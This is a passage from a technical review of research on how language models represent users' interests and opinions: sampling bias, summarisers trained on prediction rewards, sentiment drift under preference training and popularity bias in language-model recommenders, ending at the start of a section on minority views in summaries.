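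The description test was easy because it only required repeating percentages from the instructions. But the failure to sample is real, and it also occurs when the prompt contains no percentages. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, could not have fixed the worst cases. The preferred option's lead was so large that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

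A harder test used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, for which GPT-4o had to estimate the distribution of answers itself. When it answered each question as 100 different invented people, the combined answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. The distance fell to 0.22 when it was asked once for the whole distribution. This test used one finished model, so the evidence about training comes only from the comparisons between stages above.

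A stated distribution can be wrong in the other direction. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the percentages that three models stated for answers to World Values Survey questions with the probabilities the models gave each answer when they had to choose one. The most likely answer differed between the two measures on 37% of questions. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' own choices. The stated percentages tended to over-weight rare answers, as the flat profile does with chess, while the models' choices under-weighted them, like the profile with only cooking and football.

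This flatness can produce a good score by coincidence. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second-closest match between its people's opinions and the percentages given by one OLMo model, which was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly, so nearly even percentages match them well.

A model's answers can also be consistent without being accurate. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models how likely various travellers were to fly to each of 300 US airports. Each model's top destinations settled quickly over repeated requests. But different sizes of Llama named the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases, so they can't all be right. This study and the one by Liu and colleagues tested only finished models, so neither can show whether preference training made the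 stated distributions better or worse.

For a profile, these results favour asking the model to state shares directly, such as "about 60% cooking", over generating many profiles and hoping that chess appears in the right fraction of them. The model still has to count correctly or be given the counts.

### Models that are too varied

Some trained models give more varied answers than the people they are meant to represent. Skobelev and colleagues measured this with a collision ratio, which is the chance that two answers from a model match divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, or over-dispersed. If people's answers split 70/20/10 and a model's split 91/7/2, the chance of a match is 54% for the people and 83% for the model, so the ratio is about 1.5.

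The researchers tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Three models were too narrow on every survey, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. In a second test, the models wrote solutions to programming problems, and the researchers compared the structure of these programs with human solutions. Both Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

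These results don't refute the formula for the best policy, because it predicts how a policy differs from its reference model, not from people. If the reference is much more varied than people are, a policy can narrow during preference training and still end up more varied than people.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the four models on people's actual answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. On the programming problems, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. The survey answers also moved closer to people's, with the typical total variation distance falling from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. This second measure matters because a model that reversed a 70/20/10 split to 10/20/70 would also have a ratio of 1. The experiment compares models before and after supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that such training can correct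 both errors but not whether preference training caused them.

A small amount of fine-tuning could make a model's proportions worse. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one US survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before returning to about 1. Fine-tuning also needs examples with the right proportions. People's answers provide these for surveys, but a developer who wanted proportionate profiles would first need to write or generate thousands of them from histories with known shares.

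## What does preference training teach a summariser to keep and to drop?

Few developers have thousands of well-proportioned user profiles for a model to imitate. Several research groups have instead trained models to write user summaries by trial and error, rewarding a summary when it helps another model predict what the user will do or choose. Their experiments compare the same summariser before and after this training. The models had already learned to follow instructions, and some had probably had preference training, so the comparisons measure only what this extra training changed.

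### Rewarding a summary for what it predicts

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method of this kind, reinforcement learning from prediction feedback. A small Gemini model reads a user's last 50 activities, such as films and the user's ratings of them, and writes a summary. A larger Gemini model, the predictor, is given only the summary and picks the user's next activity from four options, three of them random. The summary earns 1 point for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. A KL penalty keeps the summariser close to its starting version, and a length penalty subtracts 0.003 points for every token beyond a target of 242 to 358 tokens, depending on the dataset.

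RLPF is not preference training in the strict sense, because nobody judges which of two summaries is better. *LettinGo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives such judgements from predictions. Several language models write different profiles of the same user. A Llama model then reads one profile, the user's ten latest interactions and details of another item, and predicts whether the user liked the item, disliked it or was neutral. Profiles that lead to a correct prediction are labelled preferred, and the others rejected. DPO then trains the profile writer on every pairing of a preferred profile with a rejected one.

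In both methods the predictor never changes. PLUS, the method in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026), instead trains it together with the summariser. The summariser reads a few of a user's past choices between two AI answers and describes, in under 50 or 100 words, what the user seems to want. The predictor, a reward model, reads that description and scores two new answers. It learns to predict the user's choice, and the summariser's reward is log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed.

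All three methods improved the predictions. The tasks differ, so figures are comparable only within a row:

| Method and data | What the predictor had to find | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPF, Amazon Books | Next book, from four | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| RLPF, Google Local | Next place, from four | 48.3% | 56.0% |
| RLPF, MovieLens | Next film, from four | 60.7% | 71.9% |
| LettinGo, Amazon Books | Like, neutral or dislike | 59.1% | 70.4% |
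| LettinGo, Yelp | Like, neutral or dislike | 64.9% | 70.4% |
| LettinGo, MovieLens | Like, neutral or dislike | 50.9% | 53.0% |
| PLUS, users who value one of two qualities | Preferred answer, from two | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| PLUS, users who value some of four qualities | Preferred answer, from two | 56.9% | 62.1% |

A summary can improve predictions without describing the user's interests any better. In LettinGo, if most users liked the item, a profile that makes the predictor answer "like" more often will win most comparisons, regardless of what the profile contains about categories. Something like this may have happened on Yelp, where the trained system reached 70.4% accuracy but a weighted F1 score of only 62.9. F1 is lower when a model neglects the less common answers.

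In one PLUS experiment, half the simulated users always preferred answers about cats and the other half always preferred answers about dogs, so knowing what style a user liked didn't help predict their choices. Before training, one summary described a user's liking for "short, factual information" and mentioned neither animal. A summary from the trained model described the user as interested in cats and not in dogs.

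PLUS did less well with real people. Nam and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between AI models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. For people in the training data, training the summariser raised accuracy on new conversations from 61.3% to 62.9%. For 308 people not in the training data, it lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 59.7%, while an ordinary reward model with no information about the user scored 62.9%. The researchers think the ordinary model did well by predicting the majority's choice. With about 1,000 test comparisons, differences this small could be due to chance.

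### Rewarding a summary for how it reads

Wu and colleagues also trained the same summariser on a reward closer to ordinary preference training. A language model scored each summary from 1 to 10 based on its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The predictor's accuracy at finding the next activity was lower with these summaries than with the untrained summariser's. It fell from 66.4% to 65.4% for books, from 48.3% to 45.8% for places and from 60.7% to 51.9% for films.

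Some of the summaries suggest a reason. One user had reviewed 50 books, 12 of them thrillers. The untrained summariser mentioned mystery, thriller and historical fiction. The summariser trained on quality scores named no genres and described someone looking for books that are "well-written, thought-provoking, and have a high rating". A description this vague fits almost any reader and is hard to call inaccurate, so a judge who looks mainly at the text may accept it.

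However, the training did not always remove this detail. The predictor's accuracy in guessing users' favourite categories rose from 77.4% to 77.6% for films and by two to three percentage points for books and places. Some of the trained summariser's film summaries also named genres. The evidence therefore shows that rewarding quality can lead a summariser to omit categories, but not that it usually does.

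### Why a prediction reward drops rare categories

Prediction rewards have a different weakness, which follows from the arithmetic of the reward. None of the three papers makes this argument.

Suppose a user's viewing is 70% cooking, 25% football and 5% chess, and the next video follows the same shares. The predictor has to pick the true next video from two options, one of them random. If the summary names the video's category, the predictor always picks correctly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Naming a category therefore raises the chance of success by 0.5, but only when the next video belongs to that category:

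| Category | Share | Gain from naming it | Gain if tests cover each category equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.167 |
| Football | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Chess | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.167 |

If a summary has room for only two categories, the best one names cooking and football and leaves out chess. The predictor is then right 97.5% of the time, so omitting chess reduces its accuracy very little.

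With the four answer options RLPF uses, a guess is right 25% of the time, so naming a category adds 0.75 times its share to the expected reward, or 0.0375 for chess, which has a 5% share. Each token beyond the target length lowers the reward by 0.003, so the gain from mentioning chess offsets the penalty for about 12 extra tokens. For an interest with a 1% share, the gain would offset only two, too few for a phrase such as "and the occasional chess video".

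Below the target length, extra words are not penalised, and the highest-scoring summary names every category, including one that came up only once. Stating how large each category is adds no reward, because the predictor can choose correctly from the name alone. "Enjoys cooking, football and chess" scores as well as a summary with the right proportions. The same reward can therefore under-weight chess when space is short and over-weight it when there is plenty.

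A developer could protect rare interests by testing every category equally often, as in the last column of the table. Each category would then be worth 0.167, whatever its share. But training would reward the summariser equally for keeping cooking or chess, so if space ran out, it could drop cooking, the user's main interest.

The example also assumes that the next activity follows the shares in the whole history, but recent behaviour may matter more. When Wu and colleagues gave their predictor only the last 13 films in a history, it identified the next film 73.8% of the time, about as often as with all 50 (73.3%). But with only those 13, its three guesses at the user's favourite genre included the right one just 75% of the time, compared with 91% for the full history. A reward for predicting the next film therefore does little to train the summariser to describe a steady interest that hasn't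 come up lately.

The choice of test affects what the summariser learns. When Wu and colleagues rewarded summaries for revealing the favourite genre instead of the next film, success at naming that genre rose by 25% relative to the untrained model, while success at predicting the next film fell by 7%.

### When stating a weight would help

In the example, the predictor never had to choose between two categories that were both in the summary. If the options are a cooking video and a chess video, and the site has equal numbers of each, cooking is 14 times as likely to be the right answer. A summary that included the proportions would let the predictor get 93% of these choices right, while with a flat list it would have to guess. Such choices are probably rare when the wrong options come from a huge catalogue of narrow subjects. They must be more common with films, because MovieLens has only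 19 genres and most users watch several of them.

However, a summary that only puts categories in the right order would still be enough to make the best choice. How the developer scores the prediction determines whether conveying the right strength also helps.

One alternative to RLPF's right-or-wrong score comes from Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*. Their summariser, AlignXplore+, earns the probability that the predictor gives to the user's actual choice. PLUS uses the logarithm of that probability. Suppose a user chooses cooking over football 80% of the time. One summary conveys this accurately, and the predictor gives cooking a probability of 80%. Another exaggerates, and the predictor gives it 99%. These are the average rewards:

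| Reward | Accurate summary (80%) | Exaggerated summary (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong (RLPF, LettinGo) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the actual choice (AlignXplore+) | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logarithm of that probability (PLUS) | −0.50 | −0.93 |

The right-or-wrong reward is the same for both summaries. AlignXplore+'s reward is higher for the exaggerated one, so it could teach a summariser to overstate the main interest. Only the logarithmic reward is higher for the accurate summary, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

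PLUS doesn't solve the problem for profiles, though. Its summaries describe the kind of answer a user prefers, and most of its prompts tell the summariser not to focus on the topics of particular conversations. But a developer could use the same kind of reward for summaries of interests, or reward accurate weights directly. Wu and colleagues point out that RLPF works with any closed-ended question. The predictor could therefore estimate each category's share from the summary, and the summariser's reward could rise as the estimates got closer to the true counts.

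### What happened to rare interests in practice

The papers on RLPF, LettinGo and PLUS do not report results separately for common and rare categories or preferences. An average improvement could therefore hide a loss for rare interests. If a summariser improved predictions by 10 percentage points for a category with a 70% share and worsened them by 40 points for one with a 5% share, the two changes together would still raise the average by 5 points.

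Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether a small second interest survives summarisation. They inserted films into the histories of users whose data came from conversations, and varied the films' share of each history. But they measured only how well the summary served the user's original interest, so their results show whether the main interest survives as a second one grows.

Liu and colleagues' choice of training examples could also work against rare interests. Before reinforcement learning, they train the summariser on example summaries that explain some of a user's later choices. They use only choices that a separate prediction model gives a probability of at least 90%. A single chess video in a history full of cooking is hard to predict, so it would probably be filtered out. The filter makes the training data cleaner, but it may remove the evidence a summariser needs to learn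 to keep minor interests.

The best direct evidence comes from six examples that Wu and colleagues published with counts of some of the categories in each history. One viewer's 50 films included 13 horror films, 7 dramas, 5 comedies and 3 science-fiction films. The summary produced before training listed thrillers, action and comedy, but not horror. The summary produced after training listed "comedies, dramas, horror, and science fiction". Training added horror, the largest of these categories, but the summary listed it third and didn't show that the viewer had watched more than four times as many horror films as science-fiction films. The new summary also included a claim that the viewer had enjoyed films from France and Italy, although the history contained none.

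In another history, drama was the largest genre, with 19 of the 50 films. The untrained summariser wrote that the viewer liked action, comedy and drama. The trained one began with "action movies, comedies, and thrillers" and mentioned dramas fourth. Here, training made the viewer's most common genre less prominent in the profile.

The results were better for someone whose 50 reviews included 25 of fiction, 11 of them of romance novels. The trained summariser described the reviews as "mostly fiction", with a focus on romance and historical fiction, and added an interest in nature. Historical fiction and nature each accounted for only 4 reviews, so the summary kept two small interests. The untrained summariser only copied out titles and ratings.

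Six selected examples can't show how common either error is, but they fit the argument that a summariser with enough space will list many interests without indicating how large each one is.

### Do trained summaries lose strong words?

Training that makes summaries more neutral could hide the difference between a main interest and a minor one, for example by changing "loves football" to "watches football". Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report such a neutralising effect, which they call sentiment drift, in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*.

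The researchers used Reddit posts and news articles with a clear positive or negative tone. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to imitate reference summaries, then continued with either PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, or DPO. A separate model scored the sentiment of each summary. The researchers measured how much these scores varied, with low variance suggesting that most summaries were close to neutral. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the variance was 0.210. Preference training lowered it at every setting of β, the price of moving away from the reference model:

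| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Loss compared with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

The paper gives a loss of 30–40% for PPO, but its own figures range from 12% to 65%. Variance would also fall if all the summaries became equally positive, so a fall doesn't prove that they became neutral. However, three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the preference-trained ones more neutral.

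This is one of the few studies to compare summarisers before and after preference training. It covered posts and news, not user profiles, so it doesn't show whether "loves football" would become "watches football". But it suggests that preference training can remove words a reader would use to judge how strong an interest is.

### Is the KL penalty responsible?

Krasitskii and colleagues estimated how each part of the training objective affected words that carry sentiment, and they blame the KL penalty for about 82% of the negative effect. But in their table, 82% is the share of the penalty's own effects on these words that were negative, with the other 18% positive. The negative share was 58% for the reward model and 75% for clipping, a part of PPO that limits the size of each update. These percentages don't show how much of the total negative effect each part caused.

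In a companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) calculate that the KL penalty accounts for 62% of the suppression, the reward model for 28% and clipping for 10%. They acknowledge that such estimates may depend on the starting point they choose for the calculation.

A larger problem is that the KL penalty should have the opposite effect. It discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model, which here is the supervised fine-tuned model that still used the strong words, so it should help to preserve them. Suppose the reference model uses a strong word such as "terrible" in 40% of its summaries, and the reward model deducts 0.1 points whenever the word appears. Under the formula for the best policy, a stronger penalty would keep the word's frequency closer to the original 40%. The word would appear in 8% of summaries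 with β at 0.05, 20% with β at 0.1 and 29% with β at 0.2.

The researchers found that sentiment variance moved further from the reference model's 0.210 as β increased. If the reward model had caused the loss and training had reached the best policy, the variance should have risen towards 0.210 instead. Under DPO, the variance also moved further from the reference as β increased, although a larger β should normally keep that policy closer to the reference too.

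The attribution formula may be part of the problem. As printed, it represents the penalty as log(π/π_ref) and takes the derivative with respect to the log of a word's probability under the policy. That derivative is 1 for every word, whether the policy uses it more or less often than the reference model does. The effect of a real KL penalty depends on which model uses the word more often. If training has made "terrible" rarer than in the reference model, the penalty pushes its probability back up.

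One experiment does support the researchers' explanation. When they reduced the penalty on words that carry sentiment by 30%, the variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158, recovering 42% of what had been lost. A 50% reduction raised it to 0.167, recovering 52%. The strength of the penalty therefore seems to affect sentiment in their training setup. But the formula doesn't explain why, so the cause could be incomplete training or the way the software applied the penalty.

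Two more training runs would help find the cause. One would set β to zero to show what the reward does without the penalty. The other would set β very high, which should keep the policy almost identical to the reference model and the variance close to 0.210. If the summaries still became neutral in the second run, something other than the penalty as the paper defines it must be removing the strong words.

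## How do skewed profiles and preference training change recommendations?

A language model can recommend items itself, after developers have trained it on records of what people chose, or it can write a profile that another system uses to find items. For models that recommend directly, researchers have compared the same model before and after preference training.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and DPO as the two common ways to train a language model to recommend items. In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a user's history and learns to name the item the user chose next. DPO also needs a rejected item for each example. Viewing records rarely contain one, so developers usually pick an item at random from those the user did not choose.

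### A recommender before and after DPO

In *SPRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested supervised fine-tuning and DPO on films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. They picked 100 items and sorted them into five groups by popularity. The model received no user history, so it could learn only how often people chose each item. It trained on 4,096 choices, each paired with a random rejected item. Its recommendations leaned slightly towards the most popular group after supervised fine-tuning, and nearly all of them came from that group after DPO.

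Much of this happens because the rejected items are picked at random. Suppose people chose film A eight times as often as film B. Random selection makes each film the rejected item equally often, so A is the chosen film in eight out of nine training pairs that contain both, even though nobody compared the two. DPO treats these pairs as real comparisons and gives A a reward ln 8 higher than B's.

In general, an item's reward is log(p/q), where p is how often it appears as the chosen item and q is how often it appears as the rejected one. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives the result that Gao and colleagues prove:

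π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^(1/β).

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to recommend each item as often as people chose it, so its ideal policy would recommend A eight times as often as B. If DPO starts from that policy with β at 1, the ratio becomes 64 to 1. With β at 0.1, it becomes about nine billion to 1.

### Changing the rejected items

One possible remedy is for developers to pick rejected items in proportion to their popularity. In the formula, p/q would then be 1 for every item, and DPO would leave the reference model's shares unchanged.

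SPRec uses a method called self-play, in which the model's own recommendations are the rejected items. In each round, the model recommends an item for every user in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the items users actually chose, and after that DPO trains it to prefer those items to its own recommendations. An item the model recommends too often is rejected more often, so its reward falls.

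For example, suppose a model recommends A 90% of the time and B 10% (q), while users choose A 60% of the time and B 40% (p). The ratio p/q is 0.67 for A and 4 for B. With β at 1, the best policy after the next DPO step matches the users' 60/40 split. With β at 0.5, the best policy overshoots to 20/80, although a short round of training might not reach it.

Gao and colleagues then gave the models real user histories from four datasets. The table shows the percentage of each model's recommendations that went to its three most recommended items. S-DPO and DMPO are earlier methods that use several random rejected items for each choice.

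| Dataset | Supervised only | S-DPO | DMPO | SPRec with random rejected items | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 22.2 | 15.1 |
| Goodreads (books) | 31.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 21.7 |
| Amazon (CDs and vinyl) | 26.0 | 21.2 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 16.7 |
| Steam (video games) | 39.1 | 35.1 | 29.9 | 25.3 | 25.6 |

SPRec's recommendations were less concentrated than the supervised model's on every dataset, and self-play accounted for much of the reduction on all of them except games. S-DPO and DMPO left concentration almost unchanged for films and books and reduced it for CDs and games, so neither produced the collapse seen in the 100-item test.

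The user histories may explain the difference. When the model is given a user's history, p is how often people with that history choose an item, so DPO should exaggerate the model's top prediction for that user and not simply what everyone likes. Someone who mostly watches cooking could get even more cooking and less chess, which would be a frequency bias but not a popularity bias.

SPRec also brought the mix of categories in its recommendations closer to the mix in the data, with a mismatch score 30% to 48% lower than the supervised model's. However, the score covers only the ten most popular categories in each dataset and doesn't show whether individual users kept their minor interests. Accuracy did not always improve. For books, the right item was in SPRec's top five 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% for S-DPO, though with 1,000 test cases that difference could be chance.

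Later work does not support a general rule that DPO increases popularity bias. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) reports that S-DPO and a newer method both reduced this bias compared with supervised fine-tuning. Bias here is the difference between a recommended item's popularity and the average popularity of items in the user's history.

In *RosePO*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already shown that the choice of rejected items matters. They trained Llama 3 8B using its own mistakes, items similar to the user's history, and popular items as the rejected items. They measured the popularity gap in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the recommended item is twice as popular as the user's typical item, if the logarithms are natural. For games, the gap fell from 0.246 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.174 after preference training. For films it barely moved,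 from 0.186 to 0.184. For books it went from −0.258 to −0.330. They count the change for books as an improvement, but the model was already recommending less popular books than users had been reading, and the training took it further from their habits.

Supervised fine-tuning can cause popularity bias too. *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning* (2025) attributes this to overfitting, which makes a model favour items that occur often in its training data. Adding DPO does not guarantee better recommendations either. In *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), RosePO did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. The paper attributes this partly to the need to invent rejected items.

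### Choosing an interest at random

A profile can also skew recommendations through the way another system uses it. Google's *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* describes a video platform with billions of users, where a small language model, Gemini Nano, writes the profiles. The process has five steps:

1. The system groups a user's recent videos by similarity.
2. It drops groups that contain too few videos.
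3. It takes the titles of a few videos from each remaining group.
4. The language model names one interest for each group and suggests three related topics that might be new to the user.
5. For each request, the system picks one named interest and one new topic at random, finds matching videos, and passes them to the ranking model that decides what the user sees.

Suppose each category forms one group for the viewer with 60 cooking, 25 football, 10 travel and 5 chess videos. If a group needs at least six videos, chess disappears and the system picks each of the other three interests a third of the time. That is 3.3 times travel's share of the videos but only 0.56 times cooking's. If the minimum is five, chess stays and the system picks it a quarter of the time, or five times its share. A single chess video could therefore determine whether the system ignores the interest or heavily over-weights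 it.

The language model can't correct this because it isn't given the group sizes. But the grouping sometimes helps. If cooking splits into baking, street food and restaurant reviews, the system has five interests to choose from and picks a cooking one 60% of the time. Similarly, for one real user, the model wrote "bengali tv shows" from an ungrouped list of titles, but wrote three labels, each about particular Bengali series, when the titles were grouped.

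The researchers say they dropped small groups in the text-based grouping they used to prepare training data. The live test grouped videos by how they looked and sounded, so the effect on small interests may have been different.

They chose random selection deliberately. Always using the highest-scoring interest would show people the same things until the next profile update, whereas random selection gives them more variety within a visit. It also brings back older interests, which counteracts the existing recommender's strong bias toward recent activity. These aims are reasonable, but they don't require every interest to have an equal chance. The system could pick interests at random in proportion to their shares, or with chances somewhere between proportional and equal.

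In a survey of thousands of US users, over 80% said a label summarised a group of their videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% said they were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. In a second survey, 57% preferred the model's labels to topics from an existing knowledge database, and another 20% rated the two equally.

The complaints are more informative about frequency bias. The researchers sorted most of them into four types: missing main interests, interests inferred from sporadic activity, outdated interests and repetitive labels. The first type is clearly under-weighting and the second is clearly over-weighting, but the paper doesn't say how common each type was.

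The live test lasted more than 30 days and compared the new system with the existing recommender. Watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%, and the number of active users rose by 0.03%. All three gains were statistically significant. Most of the improvement in satisfied watch time came from people who used the platform less. The researchers suggest that these users have fewer interests, so a random pick is more likely to be one of their main interests.

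Videos found through the suggested new topics appeared 41% less often than those found through existing interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The ranking model may have let through only the strongest candidates, which would partly explain the higher watch rate.

The live test measures the whole system's effect, so it can't show whether random selection helped or hurt. It also doesn't compare models before and after preference training. Gemini Nano learned the task by imitating the answers of a larger Gemini model.

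### When does a prose profile help?

Deezer listeners' ratings were only weakly related to how useful their profiles were for recommendation. In a study at Comcast, *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a recommender needs prose at all. They used the viewing histories of 10,000 people and a catalogue of about 240,000 films, programmes and sports items.

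They turned each item's title and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. One kind of profile was the average of the embeddings of everything a person had watched. For the other, a language model summarised the person's history in prose, and the same software turned the summary into an embedding. A small neural network then used either profile to rank the whole catalogue.

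The researchers called people "Explorers" if nothing they watched in the test period had appeared in their earlier history. This group made up 18% of the sample. The table shows how the prose profiles performed relative to the averages:

| Measure | Everyone | Habitual viewers | Explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched items found in the top 10 | −30.7% | −31.7% | +18.7% |
| Watched items found in the top 100 | −9.0% | −10.2% | +9.5% |
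| Portion of the catalogue recommended to anyone (top 10) | −79.8% | −78.3% | −74.0% |
| Novelty (top 10) | −17.8% | −17.5% | −18.9% |

For Explorers, the gain was statistically significant in the top 100 but not in the top 10. A second version of the prose profile, which summarised recent viewing separately, showed the same pattern.

An average stays close to what a person has watched, which suits people who return to the same titles, as every habitual viewer did at least once. A summary describes broader themes, which may help people find something new. Every viewing counts equally towards the average, so five chess videos in 100 contribute 5%. The prompt for the summary asked for a concise description "emphasizing enduring themes and recurring patterns", which could lead the model to leave chess out. However, an average of cooking and chess may not be close to either.

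The prose profiles also led to recommendations of more popular items. The study's novelty score is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of users who have watched an item. If 1 in 1,000 users had watched the typical recommended item, a 17.8% fall in the score would correspond to an item that about 1 in 300 had watched.

Sabouri and colleagues propose that profiles shift towards popular items. Web text discusses well-known films far more than obscure ones, so both the language model and the embedding software may have learned richer associations for the well-known ones. This would tend to place summaries near popular items. Alternatively, summaries of different people may simply resemble one another, which would also narrow the range of recommendations. The researchers did not test the writing and embedding steps separately. Embedding a plain list of each person's titles would help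 to show which step is responsible.

Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) report the same main findings in a companion paper, *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, but it is not a replication because it has the same four authors and uses the same dataset. They explicitly call the popularity explanation a hypothesis. They also consider giving prose profiles only to Explorers, who tend to have shorter and more varied histories. That would concentrate the pull towards popular items on the people most likely to try something new, which they say "redistributes a bias rather than removing it". Neither paper compares language models at different stages of training.

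### Are language models more biased than other recommenders?

An earlier study seems to disagree with Comcast's. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave language models a user's film history and asked for ten recommendations, with no training for the task. They compared the results with collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people watched or what the same people tend to watch together. They measured the popularity gap with logarithms, as RosePO later did:

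| Recommender | Popularity gap | Test film in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering by similar films | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| Collaborative filtering by similar users | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |

Three of the four language models had a smaller popularity gap than either conventional method, but all were much less accurate. Asking the models to match the popularity of what the user had watched reduced Claude 2.1's gap to 0.18 and GPT-4's only to 0.34. Asking for niche films lowered GPT-4's gap to −0.97 and cut its accuracy from 8.1% to 0.5%. Some of the niche suggestions may have been good films that the dataset did not contain.

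The two studies compared language models with different baselines. Collaborative filtering learns from what other people watch, so it favours popular films from the start. Comcast's averages use only the text of what one person watched. A language model can therefore easily be less biased toward popular films than collaborative filtering but more biased than Comcast's averages.

Developers also now use language models in more ways. The 2024 study covered only models that were given a user's history in the prompt, so its result is weak evidence about fine-tuned recommenders, or about systems like Google's or Comcast's in which the language model only writes the profile. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) points out that prompted models retain popularity patterns from their original training, and that models fine-tuned on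 viewing data may also absorb the patterns in that data. Fine-tuning is still attractive because prompted models remain weak at learning tastes from behaviour. In *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, Hu (2025) tested dozens of prompted models on matching users to items as a trained recommender would, and leading models put the right match first only 13% of the time.

### When recommendations become training data

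People watch some of what a service recommends, and the service later trains on what they watched. An error in a profile can therefore end up in the viewing history meant to correct it.

Suppose a flat profile leads a service to recommend chess 25% of the time to the viewer whose history is 5% chess. If the history starts at 100 videos and the viewer watches 20 recommended videos a month for five months, it grows to 200 videos, 30 of them chess. The share of chess triples to 15%, although the viewer's taste hasn't changed. If the viewer instead chose half of the new videos, in the original proportions, the share would reach 10%.

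In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated this kind of loop with data on films, books and local businesses. In each of five rounds, a system recommended to each active user as many items as that user had actually consumed in the period. The simulation added these items to the histories as if the users had chosen them, then retrained the system.

In one of the systems, GPT-4o inferred each user's age, gender, occupation and favourite genres from their history, and the recommender learned from these profiles. Among the 5,400 film viewers whose details were known, the inferred occupation was wrong for 93%, the age for 74% and the gender for 25%. GPT-4o described many of them as film critics, an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. It had apparently treated an activity in the record as a large part of the person's life. When the researchers repeated the request, the inferred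 favourite genres changed for only 4% of users, compared with 14% for disliked genres.

A wrong or exaggerated attribute affects later rounds because the recommender learns from it and its recommendations then become part of the user's history. On all three datasets, the system with generated profiles recommended more popular items than people had actually chosen, as did another system in which GPT-4o invented extra interactions for the training data. This tendency generally grew across the systems over the five rounds. The profiles changed much less; for example, the proportion of film viewers labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. A run with the correct attributes would show how much the profiles contributed to the growth in popularity bias.

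The researchers also studied a system in which a language model recommends items directly. Its recommendations were as popular as people's real choices or slightly less popular, but 4% to 13% of the items it recommended did not exist. In 86% to 92% of cases, the model gave the most attention to an item that the simulation had added to the user's history. Park and colleagues suggest that the system was reinforcing itself. But the added items were also the most recent, and models may pay more attention to recent items whatever their origin. When real choices replaced half of the added items, this share fell to between 45% and 65%, about what we would expect if recency were the reason.

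These simulations used finished language models, so they do not show whether preference training makes the loop worse. The researchers describe the version with no real choices as a stress test, not a realistic forecast. In that version, the direct recommender found up to 6.2% fewer of the films people actually watched by the fifth round. When half of the new items were real choices, it found 23.7% more.

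## What happens to minority views when a model summarises many people?

When a model summarises a hundred customer reviews in a paragraph, the rare category is an opinion that few people hold. Its share is the fraction of reviews that express it. A summary can exaggerate a minority opinion or leave it out, as it can with one person's interests.

### Proportional representation and equal coverage

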